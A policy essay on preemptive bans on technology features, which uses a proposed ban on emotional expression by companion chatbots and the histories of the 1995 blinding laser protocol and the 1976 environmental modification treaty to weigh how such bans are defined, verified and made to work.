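# Banning an AI design feature before it is widely deployed: precedents and prospects

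## What a ban on a design feature before deployment involves

A preemptive ban is a legal prohibition on something that is not yet widely used. Governments have tried such bans mostly on weapons. In 1995, states agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them in battle. A feature ban prohibits one property or function of a technology and leaves the rest lawful, which is why armies could keep their lasers for aiming and range-finding. Legislators have started to write feature bans for artificial intelligence (AI), and some hope to act before the products they target are widely used.

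A companion chatbot is an AI product built to sustain an ongoing personal or emotional relationship with its user. Suppose a legislature wants to forbid such products from expressing humanlike emotion, so that an app could no longer tell users it had missed them or act hurt when they log off. Could the legislature write that law, and would it be acting early enough for the ban to count as preemptive?

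*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported that the state's governor had signed a law against a dozen companion features in conversations with under-18s. The bill's first version, as the New York State Senate described it in January 2026, covered outputs suggesting that a chatbot "experiences human emotions". The same announcement blamed companion chatbots for "tragic outcomes", so the products were already in use, and in the sponsor's view already harmful, before the legislature acted. A general ban on emotional companions would therefore come after some people had used them, though it might still precede widespread use, depending on how "widespread" is defined.

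### When a ban comes, and where it applies

Neil Renic, who studies the regulation of armed conflict at the University of Hamburg, classifies weapons law by its timing. A University of Oxford seminar notice, *Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2020), lists three stages of regulation: *ex ante*, before anyone has used a weapon in battle; *in media res*, while the weapon is new and in limited use; and *post facto*, after long and wide use. The stages blend into one another. Nobody has fixed the number of users at which a new product becomes widespread, and the answer also depends on what one counts. A legislature can be late to regulate a technology but still early for one of its features or one group of users. For example, apps that type affectionate messages are already past the first stage, while a bedside robot that weeps might still be in it.

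When a ban is adopted is a separate question from which stage of a product's life it covers. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) lay out the stages for weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Nonproliferation agreements try to stop countries from getting the underlying technology at all. Bans such as the one on landmines don't restrict the technology but prohibit developing, producing or stockpiling the weapon. Some treaties only cap how many weapons a country may hold, and others only restrict their use in war.

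For a chatbot, the equivalent stages would be research into how a model can express emotion convincingly, training a model to do it, building that model into a product, offering the product to the public, and the conversation itself. A ban at an earlier stage prevents more, but it also blocks more legitimate work. A ban on research, for example, would also stop psychologists who want to find out whether emotional expression harms people. A ban on sale would allow their research, but it would also leave developers with a finished capability that they could release if the law changed or they decided to ignore it. Caps on quantity made sense for missiles but make little sense for software, which costs almost nothing to copy. New York's law came early in the technology's history but applies only at the last stage, when an AI companion interacts with a child.

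### Four ways to define the feature

At any stage, someone has to write down what the ban covers. There are four common ways to do this, and the one-line rules here are invented examples.

- A purpose test turns on what the makers designed a thing to do: "No company may sell a chatbot designed to convince users that it has feelings."
- An effect threshold turns on how large or lasting the harm is: "No company may operate a chatbot that causes severe emotional dependence lasting more than three months."
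- A behaviour list names the forbidden outputs or actions: "A chatbot may not state that it loves, misses or needs its user."
- A service category picks out a kind of product by what it offers: "No company may offer the public a simulated friend or partner."

Existing laws use all four approaches. The 1995 laser protocol uses a purpose test, the 1976 treaty against hostile environmental modification sets an effect threshold, New York's law lists behaviours, and China's 2026 rules on humanlike companions cover a category of service.

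The CNAS report favours defining bans on new technologies by purpose. It argues that drafters of a preemptive ban are unlikely to predict how a technology will develop in detail, so a rule about intent will outlast one about technical specifics. Delegates to the 1899 Hague conference, for example, prohibited projectiles filled with poison gas but did not think to prohibit gas released from canisters, a loophole Germany used early in the First World War. A list of banned behaviours has the same weakness, since a chatbot that may not say it misses its user can still ask why the user stayed away so long.

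A list gives engineers and judges something definite to check, though, while a purpose test leaves them arguing about what the designers intended. A company can always describe a simulated romantic partner as a wellness tool. An effect threshold is poorly suited to acting early, because someone has to suffer the harm before anyone can measure it. A service category is easy to apply to a product advertised as a companion, but it may miss general-purpose chatbots that some users treat as companions.

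Simplicity also matters, because states find it easier to coordinate on "no gas" than on a rule that permits a weapon in some circumstances and forbids it in others. The landmine and cluster munition treaties have complicated rules, but the CNAS report points out that their drafters put the complications into the definitions and kept the prohibition itself absolute. Anyone drafting a feature ban could try the same thing, but most of the political fight would then be over the definitions, which the public is less likely to follow.

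### Dual use and verification

A technology or feature is dual use when it serves both legitimate purposes and the one lawmakers want to ban. In arms control, the term usually refers to military and civilian applications. In chatbots, the same feature can appear in harmful conversations and in harmless or helpful ones. A warm tone may keep a lonely teenager typing until three in the morning, but it may also calm a frightened teenager long enough to call a doctor. Actors' voices in games, practice partners for language learners and characters in interactive fiction also express emotion for legitimate purposes.

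Nearly everything is dual use to some degree, but two factors make a ban on a dual-use technology harder to verify. The first is how hard it is for outsiders to tell the two uses apart. Many military drones look just like civilian ones, whereas a battleship is easy to distinguish from a cargo ship. The second is how much the technology is involved in everything else its owner does. Inspectors who visit a shipyard to count battleships will also see many things the navy wants to keep secret. When the uses look alike and the technology is everywhere, inspections have to be more intrusive than states will accept. Emotional expression in a chatbot seems to present both problems, because the same model writes comforting sentences, manipulative ones, and the user's emails.

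Verification is how others check whether people are obeying a ban, and it is difficult for software. The CNAS report notes that a "smart" bomb can look the same from the outside as a "dumb" one, and that a state could pass an inspection and then update its software after the inspectors had left. The report considers several ways around this, including limits on physical characteristics and on computing infrastructure, but the most relevant to chatbots is to regulate behaviour that outsiders can observe. Companion apps are easier to observe than most weapons or an enemy's command system, because a regulator can open an account and talk to the companion. But some companions adapt to their users, so an hour of testing may not show what a user sees after six months.

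Countries also have a different reason to verify compliance than consumer regulators do. AMC Insights (2026), from a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, found that the most durable verification regimes arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way of detecting it. Fear of the other side's cheating kept them participating. A domestic ban can instead be enforced through the courts. In New York the attorney general can sue a developer, and Levy lists possible penalties that include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying its data. This large difference from the weapons cases mostly favours the chatbot bans.

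A ban on a single feature is also easier to keep than a ban on AI as a whole. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a submarine, and the CNAS report compares a pledge of "no AI" in war to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Nobody could have kept such a pledge or said where its limits lay, but states did restrict some products of industrial chemistry, such as exploding bullets. People give up less under a narrow ban, and they often keep a substitute. Under the laser protocol, for example, armies may still dazzle an enemy temporarily. Substitutes can also undermine a ban, since a company that removes declarations of love from its chatbot may keep users just as attached by other means.

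### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard objection to acting early comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is new, people can still change it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

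*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, separates the dilemma into conditions of knowledge and conditions of control. Regulators know little at first because a technology's effects depend on the products that companies build with it and the habits that people form around those products. Later, they have little control because businesses and customers have a stake in keeping things as they are. Taken literally, the dilemma would make it futile to regulate any technology, but the article shows that regulation has not always been futile. If a new factory process emits a familiar pollutant, regulators already understand the danger. The risks of nuclear power and aviation are hard to calculate, but a fairly small number of competent operators can build in several layers of protection. Where the risk comes from research itself, public funders can pause the work.

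Regulators have had more trouble with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend on how people react to a technology, and poorly defined technologies. Emotional chatbots fit at least two of these descriptions. One user may confide in a companion and then ring a friend, while another stops ringing friends, and examining the software will not show in advance which is more common. The article also lists artificial intelligence among the labels that cover too many different things to regulate sensibly. A ban on a specific feature reduces this vagueness, because "declarations of love" is easier to define than "AI", but it does not reduce the uncertainty about how users will react.

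*Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that the best time to ban a weapon is during a "viability window", when a battle-ready version seems imminent but no one has used it yet. Governments dismissed blinding lasers as science fiction for most of a decade, and their indifference faded only once such weapons were close to the market. The argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on the successful ban on blinding lasers, which are hardware. A software company can release a new feature to all its users in an afternoon, which leaves a very short window for a ban. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, by Shaw, Herzog and Potter, similarly argues that the leading AI laboratories can alter security faster than states can design regulations.

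Rabitz, in *A theory of international technology regulation*, doubts that opportunities for international rules arise very often. At first, the countries that invent a technology want different things from the countries that do not have it. By the time their interests converge, the technology has its own infrastructure and lobby groups, and a new treaty tends to formalize existing practice. A national legislature at least avoids the first problem, because it can regulate its own market without other countries' consent.

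Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, including keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that can be corrected later. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. The advice supports delaying a product that would be hard to withdraw once people depend on it, and it applies equally to the ban itself. A ban that lawmakers can easily revise, through an expiry date or a list that a regulator may amend, does less damage if they guessed wrong.

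### What decides whether a ban works

Scharre and Lamberth explain why arms control succeeds or fails with two variables, desirability and feasibility. Desirability is the balance between a weapon's military value and its perceived horribleness, which covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate killing, and threats to stability or the social order. Feasibility depends on whether states are clear about what they are giving up, can comply in practice, and can verify that others comply, and on how many states have to agree. Control is most likely to succeed when both are high. Early twentieth-century limits on submarines and bombing were desirable enough for states to adopt them, but they failed in wartime because commanders found they could not follow the rules and still use the weapons.

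Military value matters most of all these factors. The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, whose lists of criteria Scharre and Lamberth build on, roughly agree. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but states keep them because nothing else serves the same purpose. If most successful bans concern weapons that were not especially effective, the bans may have done little, and the weapons may have disappeared anyway. Chemical weapons are the best counterexample. They have obvious uses, if only because they force the enemy to fight in gas masks, yet most states have refrained from using them.

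With chatbots, commercial value takes the place of military value. Many people also want an affectionate chatbot, so part of the demand for the feature comes from the people the ban is supposed to protect. This complication does not arise with weapons such as blinding lasers, which no soldier wants to be targeted with.

Before a technology is in use, people can only predict how useful it will be, and their predictions are often too high or too low. High expectations usually lead to opposition to a ban, but they can also lead rivals who expect to be behind to support one. A state that fears another's air force has a reason to favour limits on bombing, and a company with no AI companion product loses nothing by supporting limits on AI companions.

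Campaigners for an early ban are also handicapped by having no victims to point to. They have to shock people by comparing the new technology to something already abhorred, as opponents of blinding lasers did with the gas attacks of the First World War. Campaigners against companion chatbots can point to affected families, which makes their case easier to put to a legislature but also suggests that it is too late for a strictly preemptive ban.

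Another argument for acting early, even clumsily, is that later laws build on earlier ones. The 1868 ban on exploding bullets helped produce the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, and the 1997 landmine treaty probably made the 2008 cluster munition treaty easier to achieve. On this view, the value of an early rule depends on both what it prevented and what later lawmakers built on it. Scharre and Lamberth accept that successful rules lead to others, but they count an agreement as a success only if it restrained somebody's behaviour. This stricter test seems better for a legislature deciding what to do now, because almost any failed rule can be described as the ancestor of some later law, and later laws can copy a bad definition as easily as a good one.

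These arguments suggest five questions to put to any ban of this kind, past or proposed:

- Definition: how does the text identify the thing it prohibits?
- Demand: who wanted the thing, and how much would they lose without it?
- Legitimate uses: what did the drafters have to spare?
- Checking: how could outsiders find out whether anyone was breaking the rule?
- Outcome: what happened afterwards, and would it have happened without the ban?

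## The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons

On 13 October 1995, at a conference in Vienna, states added the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (Protocol IV) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that lets its members attach rules for new weapons.

The fullest accounts come from people who wanted the ban, so they are not neutral. Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, described the campaign and the negotiations in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). Peters, a consultant to Human Rights Watch, which also campaigned for the ban, covered the same events in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). Both are frank about what the campaigners failed to get. Doswald-Beck also noted that no complete official record of the talks existed.

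A laser can blind with very little power because the cornea and lens focus visible and near-infrared light onto a tiny spot on the retina. *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), a US Army legal opinion available from the ICRC, says this concentrates the light's energy about 100,000 times. Binoculars make the injury worse because they gather more of the beam. The weapon is silent, and a soldier may not know that anyone has used it.

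### The campaign, 1986 to 1994

According to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995), Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked the International Conference of the Red Cross, where governments meet the Red Cross societies, to declare that using lasers against people was illegal because it caused unnecessary suffering. A few states that were interested in the weapons objected, and there was little debate because most of the others knew nothing about such weapons and thought they were science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden met the same indifference at the United Nations that year and the next.

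In the 1988 memorandum that the ICRC reprinted, the Army's lawyers treated the rejected proposals as evidence that blinding lasers were lawful, reasoning that nobody would need a new rule if the weapons were already illegal. A failed early attempt at a ban can therefore leave its supporters worse off, at least where the existing law is unsettled.

The lawyers also had better arguments. Bullets and shell fragments blind soldiers too, and often kill them, so a laser was arguably more humane. Lawful weapons also cause many other lasting injuries. And everyone accepted that soldiers riding on a tank might lose their sight when an enemy gunner used a laser to measure the distance to it, so the lawyers asked why it should be illegal to aim one at a soldier walking ten metres away.

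The ICRC responded by gathering evidence at four meetings of experts:

- In June 1989, laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers discussed whether anyone was likely to make the weapons in quantity and whether they would really blind.
- In May and June 1990, a smaller group studied the technical and medical details.
- In November 1990, doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban kept saying that it was better to be blind than dead.
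- In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, discussed the law. They disagreed about whether blinding was already illegal, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule.

The medical evidence weakened the "better blind than dead" argument. Peters reported that conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they injure, so a soldier shot instead of blinded would usually survive. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but blinded soldiers never do. Human Rights Watch added that an army would probably shoot the soldiers it had just blinded, so lasers would make killing easier instead of replacing it.

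Campaigners also relied on the Martens Clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague peace conference. In situations that no treaty covers, it leaves soldiers and civilians under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". A new weapon is therefore not automatically lawful just because no treaty specifically prohibits it. But Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* acknowledged in 2015 that lawyers disagree about how much legal force the clause has on its own. Some treat humanity and public conscience as independent legal tests that a weapon can fail, while others treat them only as a guide to interpreting existing rules.

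For lasers, the clause served mostly as a reason to write a new rule. Doswald-Beck invoked it this way at the 1991 meeting. In 1994, Sweden told other governments that a general principle could not settle whether a particular weapon was legal. Sweden seems to have been right, since the US Army and the ICRC both accepted the rule against unnecessary suffering and drew opposite conclusions from it.

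The campaign then needed a conference at which governments could negotiate a ban. Governments had agreed to review the 1980 convention because of public anger about landmines, and most did not want to be distracted from that issue. Only persistent pressure from Sweden kept a new protocol on blinding lasers possible.

In September 1994 the ICRC published a brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a cover picture of First World War soldiers blinded by chemical weapons. The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and veterans' groups joined the campaign, and the European Parliament and the Organization of African Unity later passed resolutions about landmines that also endorsed a ban on blinding lasers.

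By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol. Only the United States opposed having one at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits".

### Two products and a reversal in Washington

That spring the Chinese arms company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber", the ZM-87, at an arms fair in Southeast Asia. One of the main applications listed in the sales leaflet was to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. According to company figures given in Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the device weighed about 33 kilograms with its tripod and could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres. The range rose to nearly five kilometres against someone looking through a sight with sevenfold magnification.

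The US Army's rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS) was about to go into production. Its official targets were optical and electronic sights, but the Army also stated that the weapon could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres).

Doswald-Beck thought these products helped the campaign, because government ministries could no longer assume that blinding lasers were far off. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, several of them previously unknown to the public. Arkin, a military analyst and consultant to the group, described an intense argument inside the Pentagon that summer. A general had already refused to let troops in Somalia use experimental lasers to dazzle people. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, asking for a policy against deliberate blinding.

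On 31 August, the Army signed a $16.8 million contract for 50 working LCMS units and 25 for training, as the start of a programme for about 2,500. The next day, Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of "lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations for a ban.

Human Rights Watch welcomed the change but suspected that officials had worded it to protect the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), since the term "unenhanced" vision excluded anyone looking through a gunsight. Yet on 5 October, the day negotiators in Vienna settled the text, the deputy defence secretary ordered the Army to end the programme.

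### From the drafts to the final text

The ICRC wanted a prohibition that was easy to remember: "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited." A second sentence would have banned the use of laser weapons against eyesight. The ICRC's wording did not depend on intent and would have covered any blinding device invented later. Sweden's proposal covered only lasers and applied where serious damage to eyesight was the intended or expected result.

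In January 1995 the chairman of the preparatory talks combined the ideas into a draft of three short articles. The final protocol differs from this draft on almost every point.

| Subject | Draft of January 1995 | Protocol of October 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| The banned weapon | Lasers "primarily designed to blind" | Lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, even if they have other functions |
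| Whose eyes count | Anyone's | People using the naked eye, glasses or contact lenses |
| Blinding people with other lasers | Prohibited "as a method of warfare" | States must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid it |
| Incidental blinding | Exempt | Exempt, including from lasers used against optical equipment |
| Production | In brackets, for later decision | Not mentioned |
| Transfer to others | Not mentioned | Prohibited |
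| Meaning of permanent blindness | Not defined | Irreversible, seriously disabling loss of vision, worse than 20/200 with both eyes |

Several governments were willing to give up blinding people with lasers but rejected a general ban on blinding that named no weapon. Britain and the United States then opposed the narrower sentence in the chairman's draft, about using laser beams against eyesight. Soldiers used lasers every day to measure distances and mark targets, and the two governments feared charges of war crimes when one of these lasers eventually blinded somebody by accident. The British delegation said that it would have to restrict ordinary lasers to be safe, which would make other weapons less accurate. The Americans also called "method of warfare" ambiguous, although Peters pointed out that earlier treaties had used the phrase.

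Germany replied that governments should worry more about soldiers becoming victims than about soldiers being prosecuted. It suggested a ban on ordering anyone to blind people. China found this too weak because a soldier could still blind people without orders. Others thought it did not solve the liability problem, since soldiers also give orders.

A small working group then proposed that states instruct their forces to use lasers "in accordance with their normal function". Sweden thought this too vague and reopened the talks late on 3 October. A few delegations produced the present Article 2, which requires precautions, including training. Doswald-Beck could not say how they had reached it.

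The German delegation had the better argument, since criminal courts routinely distinguish deliberate acts from accidents and the draft already exempted incidental blinding. But the conference was likely to require consensus, so the argument would not be enough if Britain or the United States still refused to agree.

The conference dropped the word "produce" for a different reason. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate. The chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. It is not obvious why states could not have accepted an unverified ban on production, since at Austria's urging they accepted a ban on transfers without any means of checking shipments. The protocol therefore allows a state to research, build and stockpile blinding lasers, provided it does not use or transfer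 them.

### What the wording covers

Article 1 applies to weapons based on what they were designed to do, and delegates disagreed about how strict this test should be. The French took "specifically designed" to mean designed exclusively to blind, which would have let a manufacturer avoid the ban by adding a second function. The British preferred "primarily". The Americans said a weapon should count if blinding was only one of its purposes. The ICRC urged them to write this into the text, and the article now covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

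The ZM-87 would have failed this test because of what its own leaflet said. The LCMS is a harder case, because Army lawyers had written in 1994 that its main effect was to disrupt optical devices and that its effect on people was "ancillary". Whether an ancillary effect counts as a function depends on what the designers wrote and how the Army trains its soldiers, and outsiders may not have access to either.

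The phrase "unenhanced vision" leaves a larger gap. American delegates wanted it so that armies could keep lasers for use against optical systems. This makes sense for a camera or an electronic night sight, where the beam damages a sensor and the operator is looking at a screen. But a beam aimed at ordinary binoculars passes through the glass without harming it and burns the user's eye.

Doswald-Beck argued that nobody could honestly call such an injury "incidental or collateral", the words Article 3 uses for its exemption. This reading of Article 3 is convincing, but Articles 1 and 2 don't protect people using binoculars, so a weapon designed only to blind people through magnifying lenses still seems to fall outside the prohibition.

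Article 4 defines permanent blindness using a threshold of 20/200 on the Snellen eye chart. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight sees at 200 feet. The United States wanted a number so that states could tell whether someone had broken the rule, and one delegation added that its weapons designers needed one too. The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have required a worse injury, but the delegates chose 20/200.

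Professor Marshall, an eye specialist, told delegates that the Snellen scale was poorly suited to laser injuries. It measures how blurred a person's sight is, which suits cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. It also doesn't measure damage to the field of vision. The delegates knew this but kept the Snellen threshold because no other measure had international recognition. Drafters who want a precise threshold for emotional dependence on a chatbot could easily end up in the same position, using a questionnaire that psychologists designed for something else.

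### A dazzler at 300 metres and at 50

A dazzler is a laser that temporarily overwhelms a person's sight with glare. Soldiers use it, for example, to warn a driver approaching a checkpoint before opening fire. Drollette (2014), a former editor at a laser magazine, warned that a device bright enough to dazzle at 300 metres can permanently damage an eye at 50 metres. This is mostly because the beam spreads out as it travels. If its width grows in proportion to distance, it covers 36 times as much area at 300 metres as at 50, so an eye at 50 metres receives about 36 times as much light.

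Under Article 1, a laser device is lawful if its makers designed it only to dazzle, even if everyone knows that it can also blind. If the same device came with a manual on how to blind people at close range, blinding would be one of its combat functions and the weapon would be illegal.

Article 2 still requires the army to take feasible precautions. It could train soldiers not to fire at short range, but an automatic cut-off is more reliable, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover the 250 metres between where the beam is safe and where it can injure. One model, the LA9, has a built-in radar that switches off the beam when it detects someone closer than 41 metres.

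If a soldier starts dazzling the driver at 300 metres and keeps the beam on too long, the injury is probably incidental, so Article 3 exempts it from the prohibition. The army may still have broken Article 2 if it never trained the soldier. The text deals badly with the cruellest case, in which the soldier waits until the car is 50 metres away in order to blind the driver. The device is not a prohibited weapon, and Article 2 places its duty on states, not on individual soldiers.

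Doswald-Beck concluded that commanders at least could not order such an attack. Mexico, Ecuador and Iran declared in Vienna that the protocol outlawed deliberate blinding altogether, but the United States objected to such statements.

A passenger in the car who was watching the checkpoint through binoculars might suffer an eye burn at a distance that is safe for the driver, but this would not count as harm to unenhanced vision. A driver who permanently lost the sight of one eye would also not be permanently blind under Article 4, because the test uses both eyes together.

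### Rangefinders and the lack of inspectors

Most of these gaps exist because states wanted to protect laser rangefinders, which measure the distance to a target, and target designators, which mark a target so that a missile or bomb can find it. Both devices are common, and both can blind. Peters noted that the rangefinder on the American M1 tank, like those on many other systems, works at a wavelength that reaches the retina. Some rangefinders have nearly the same technical specifications as laser weapons.

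Negotiators could not have separated laser weapons from rangefinders by power or wavelength without banning equipment that their armies relied on, and nobody proposed a technical description. Human Rights Watch distinguished them by function: a laser weapon does the damage with its beam, while a rangefinder helps another weapon do it. The protocol similarly leaves rangefinders outside Article 1 because they are not designed to blind, and Article 3 exempts blinding that is incidental to their use. Article 2 puts some pressure on armies to make rangefinders safer, and a few had begun to introduce eye-safe models by 1996.

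The protocol has no inspectors, no reporting duty and no procedure for complaints. Austria proposed a mild article under which states would consult one another about problems. India supported it strongly, but delegates ran out of time. Checking compliance has depended on what outsiders can find. Before the ban, Norinco revealed its laser weapon in an advertisement, and Human Rights Watch obtained US military documents under the Freedom of Information Act. These methods work on a company that wants customers or a government that must answer records requests, but they would reveal little about a secret programme in a closed state.

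### Compliance since 1995

The early signs were good. The United States cancelled the LCMS, and Doswald-Beck reported indications that Norinco had withdrawn the ZM-87. She knew of no other such programme still running. She also noted that governments were showing more restraint than the ban's wording required, since a state could have argued that the LCMS was permitted as a weapon against optics.

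On 1 November 1995, less than three weeks after the vote, a US Army lawyer wrote that states had meant to prohibit only the mass blinding of soldiers, and that blinding an individual remained legal. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans, who had both pressed for the ban, protested that this would make the protocol meaningless. In May 1996 Defense Secretary William Perry rejected the lawyer's interpretation. He also wrote that the Pentagon had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using", which partly made up for the missing ban on production. No court or treaty body could settle the question, so the outcome depended on a defense secretary who agreed with the campaigners.

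Research continued after the ban. In 2000, according to Drollette, researchers with Air Force funding said they were studying how to protect American soldiers by finding out which laser settings did the most damage to the eye. They admitted that others could easily use the results to blind an enemy.

Dazzlers have caused most of the later concern. British troops used them in Afghanistan, and American troops used them in both Afghanistan and Iraq. In 2009, one American soldier was blinded in one eye and three others needed medical evacuation from Iraq after accidents with their own side's lasers, as VICE reported, citing *Wired*. These injuries show that the danger is real, but they are poor evidence of a violation because nobody seems to have intended them. Drollette complained that manufacturers were "tiptoeing closer and closer to the line". Under a purpose test, this is legal as long as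 causing permanent blindness is not a stated purpose of the weapon.

Larger lasers raise similar questions. *China's LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV* (Hera, Daniel and Miftahur, 2026) treats the new weapon as dual use and notes that China and Indonesia have unequal obligations because only China has joined the protocol.

Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that states had never produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict. This claim is probably too strong. Doswald-Beck mentioned in a footnote that Britain had put a blinding laser, the "Laser Dazzle Sight", on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrawn it. Human Rights Watch's 1995 report quoted US military intelligence, which thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq war. A safer claim is that no army is known to have adopted blinding as a regular method of fighting, before the ban or since.

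The protocol came into force in July 1998. By March 2025 it had 111 parties, 17 fewer than the convention it belongs to, according to the UN disarmament office's list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. Iran, which had interpreted the protocol broadly in Vienna, has joined neither the protocol nor the convention. North Korea, Syria and Indonesia are also among the states outside the convention.

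The protocol's scope is also somewhat unclear. Delegates had agreed that it should cover civil wars, but they planned to copy the wording from the landmine rules, and the landmine talks collapsed. Many states have addressed this through declarations. The Dutch government's treaty database lists statements by Germany, Canada, Italy and others that they will also observe the relevant rules in peacetime. The United States added in January 2009 that others should judge a commander's precautions only by the information reasonably available at the time.

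### Why the ban succeeded

Delegates went to the Vienna conference mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, which had maimed large numbers of civilians and caused a public outcry. Those talks ended in deadlock, while the protocol on blinding lasers, which had hardly any known victims, passed by consensus. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that revulsion was not the decisive factor. The obvious difference is that armies already used landmines and had something to lose.

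There is good evidence that blinding lasers were not very useful. They need a clear line of sight, and smoke or dust weakens the beam. Their operators can't easily tell whether they have hit a target, as a rifleman usually can. Long-range guided weapons already served much of the same purpose. None of the experts at the ICRC's meetings argued that the lasers were essential. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said after the reversal that many people were uncomfortable with blinding and that "there were no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

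This explanation needs some caution, because Human Rights Watch wanted to show that the weapons were useless and Lodal was defending a decision already taken. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons. The Marine Corps ranked a laser of this kind fourteenth among the 29 types of equipment it most needed for close combat. The weapons had some value, but few senior officers were willing to argue for them. Companion chatbots are different because emotional expression is a major part of what their makers sell.

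Fear of proliferation explains the timing better than the lasers' low value, since they were no less useful in September 1995 than in January. The experts had warned in 1991 that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most, and Norinco's stall at the arms fair suggested that the lead would be much shorter. The Marines worried that enemy lasers could stop them from using binoculars or even looking towards the enemy. An army with so many optical instruments had more reason than most to want nobody to have the weapon.

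The ICRC may have exaggerated how quickly blinding lasers would spread. It told the conference that they would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, whereas the Army expected to pay $85,000 to $100,000 for each LCMS. The ICRC was assuming mass production, and its prediction might have come true eventually, but nobody had shown that it would.

Revulsion at blinding lasers did more to put the subject on the agenda than to settle it. It persuaded 25 governments and many doctors and veterans, and it gave members of Congress a reason to write to Perry. It had not changed the Pentagon's position in the nine years since the Swedish and Swiss resolution. But once officials had to defend the programmes in public, their discomfort and the weak military case reinforced each other.

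The text was narrow largely because American support depended on it. Adoption was likely to require consensus, so other governments could not have adopted a protocol that the United States opposed, and much of the language of Article 1 came from Perry's statement of 1 September. A stricter draft would have pleased most delegations but might have produced no treaty. The campaigners accepted the exemption for optics and got a ban within six weeks of the American reversal.

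The protocol's own effect is harder to judge. Without the campaign, the Army would probably have received its fifty lasers and might have bought thousands more. But the Pentagon cancelled them eight days before the conference adopted the ban and almost three years before it became binding, and the LCMS might have been legal under the final text. Publicity and a change of policy stopped that weapon. The protocol made it harder for a later defence secretary to reverse the policy, and it gave other governments some assurance that they would not be giving up blinding lasers alone.

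## The 1976 treaty against hostile environmental modification

The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), agreed in 1976, forbids its members to turn natural processes into weapons against one another. At the time, nobody knew how to produce the effects governments feared most, such as artificial earthquakes and steered hurricanes. Blinding lasers were closer to use when states banned them, since one company was already offering such a weapon for sale. But ENMOD also followed a real programme, in which the United States spent more than five years secretly trying to make rain fall on its enemy's supply routes.

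### Rainmaking over the Ho Chi Minh Trail

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south along tracks through Laos that turned to mud in the rainy season, and the Pentagon wanted to keep them muddy for longer. In October 1966 a test team seeded clouds over southern Laos 56 times, and more than 85 percent of the clouds reacted as hoped. Regular seeding flights began in March 1967.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Weather Modification* (1974) records a top-secret briefing in March 1974 at which Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster described the programme to senators. Aircraft dropped cartridges of silver or lead iodide into the rising air inside a cloud. The chemical made very cold water droplets freeze, which released heat, so the air rose faster and drew in more moisture from below. The upper part of the cloud usually doubled in volume within five minutes and then collapsed as rain. Crews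 flew 2,602 sorties and used 47,409 cartridges, and the programme cost about $3.6 million a year. The aim was to soften roads, cause landslides and wash out river crossings.

Nobody knows how well the cloud seeding worked. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it had increased rainfall by up to 30 percent in limited areas, but there were too few ground stations to check. Soyster also said that rainfall naturally varied more from year to year than the seeding could change it.

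According to The VVA Veteran, a magazine for Vietnam veterans, the State Department had approved the flights on the understanding that they would end if they became legally or politically controversial. Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War* traces the first disclosure to a newspaper column by Jack Anderson in March 1971. Senator Claiborne Pell then asked the Pentagon about it for three months, learned only that the answer was classified, and published the correspondence. Melvin Laird, a former defense secretary, admitted to the seeding in January 1974. Pell told the officials at the briefing that rain itself was not the main worry and asked, "when you open Pandora's box, what comes out with it?" (quoted in Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war*).

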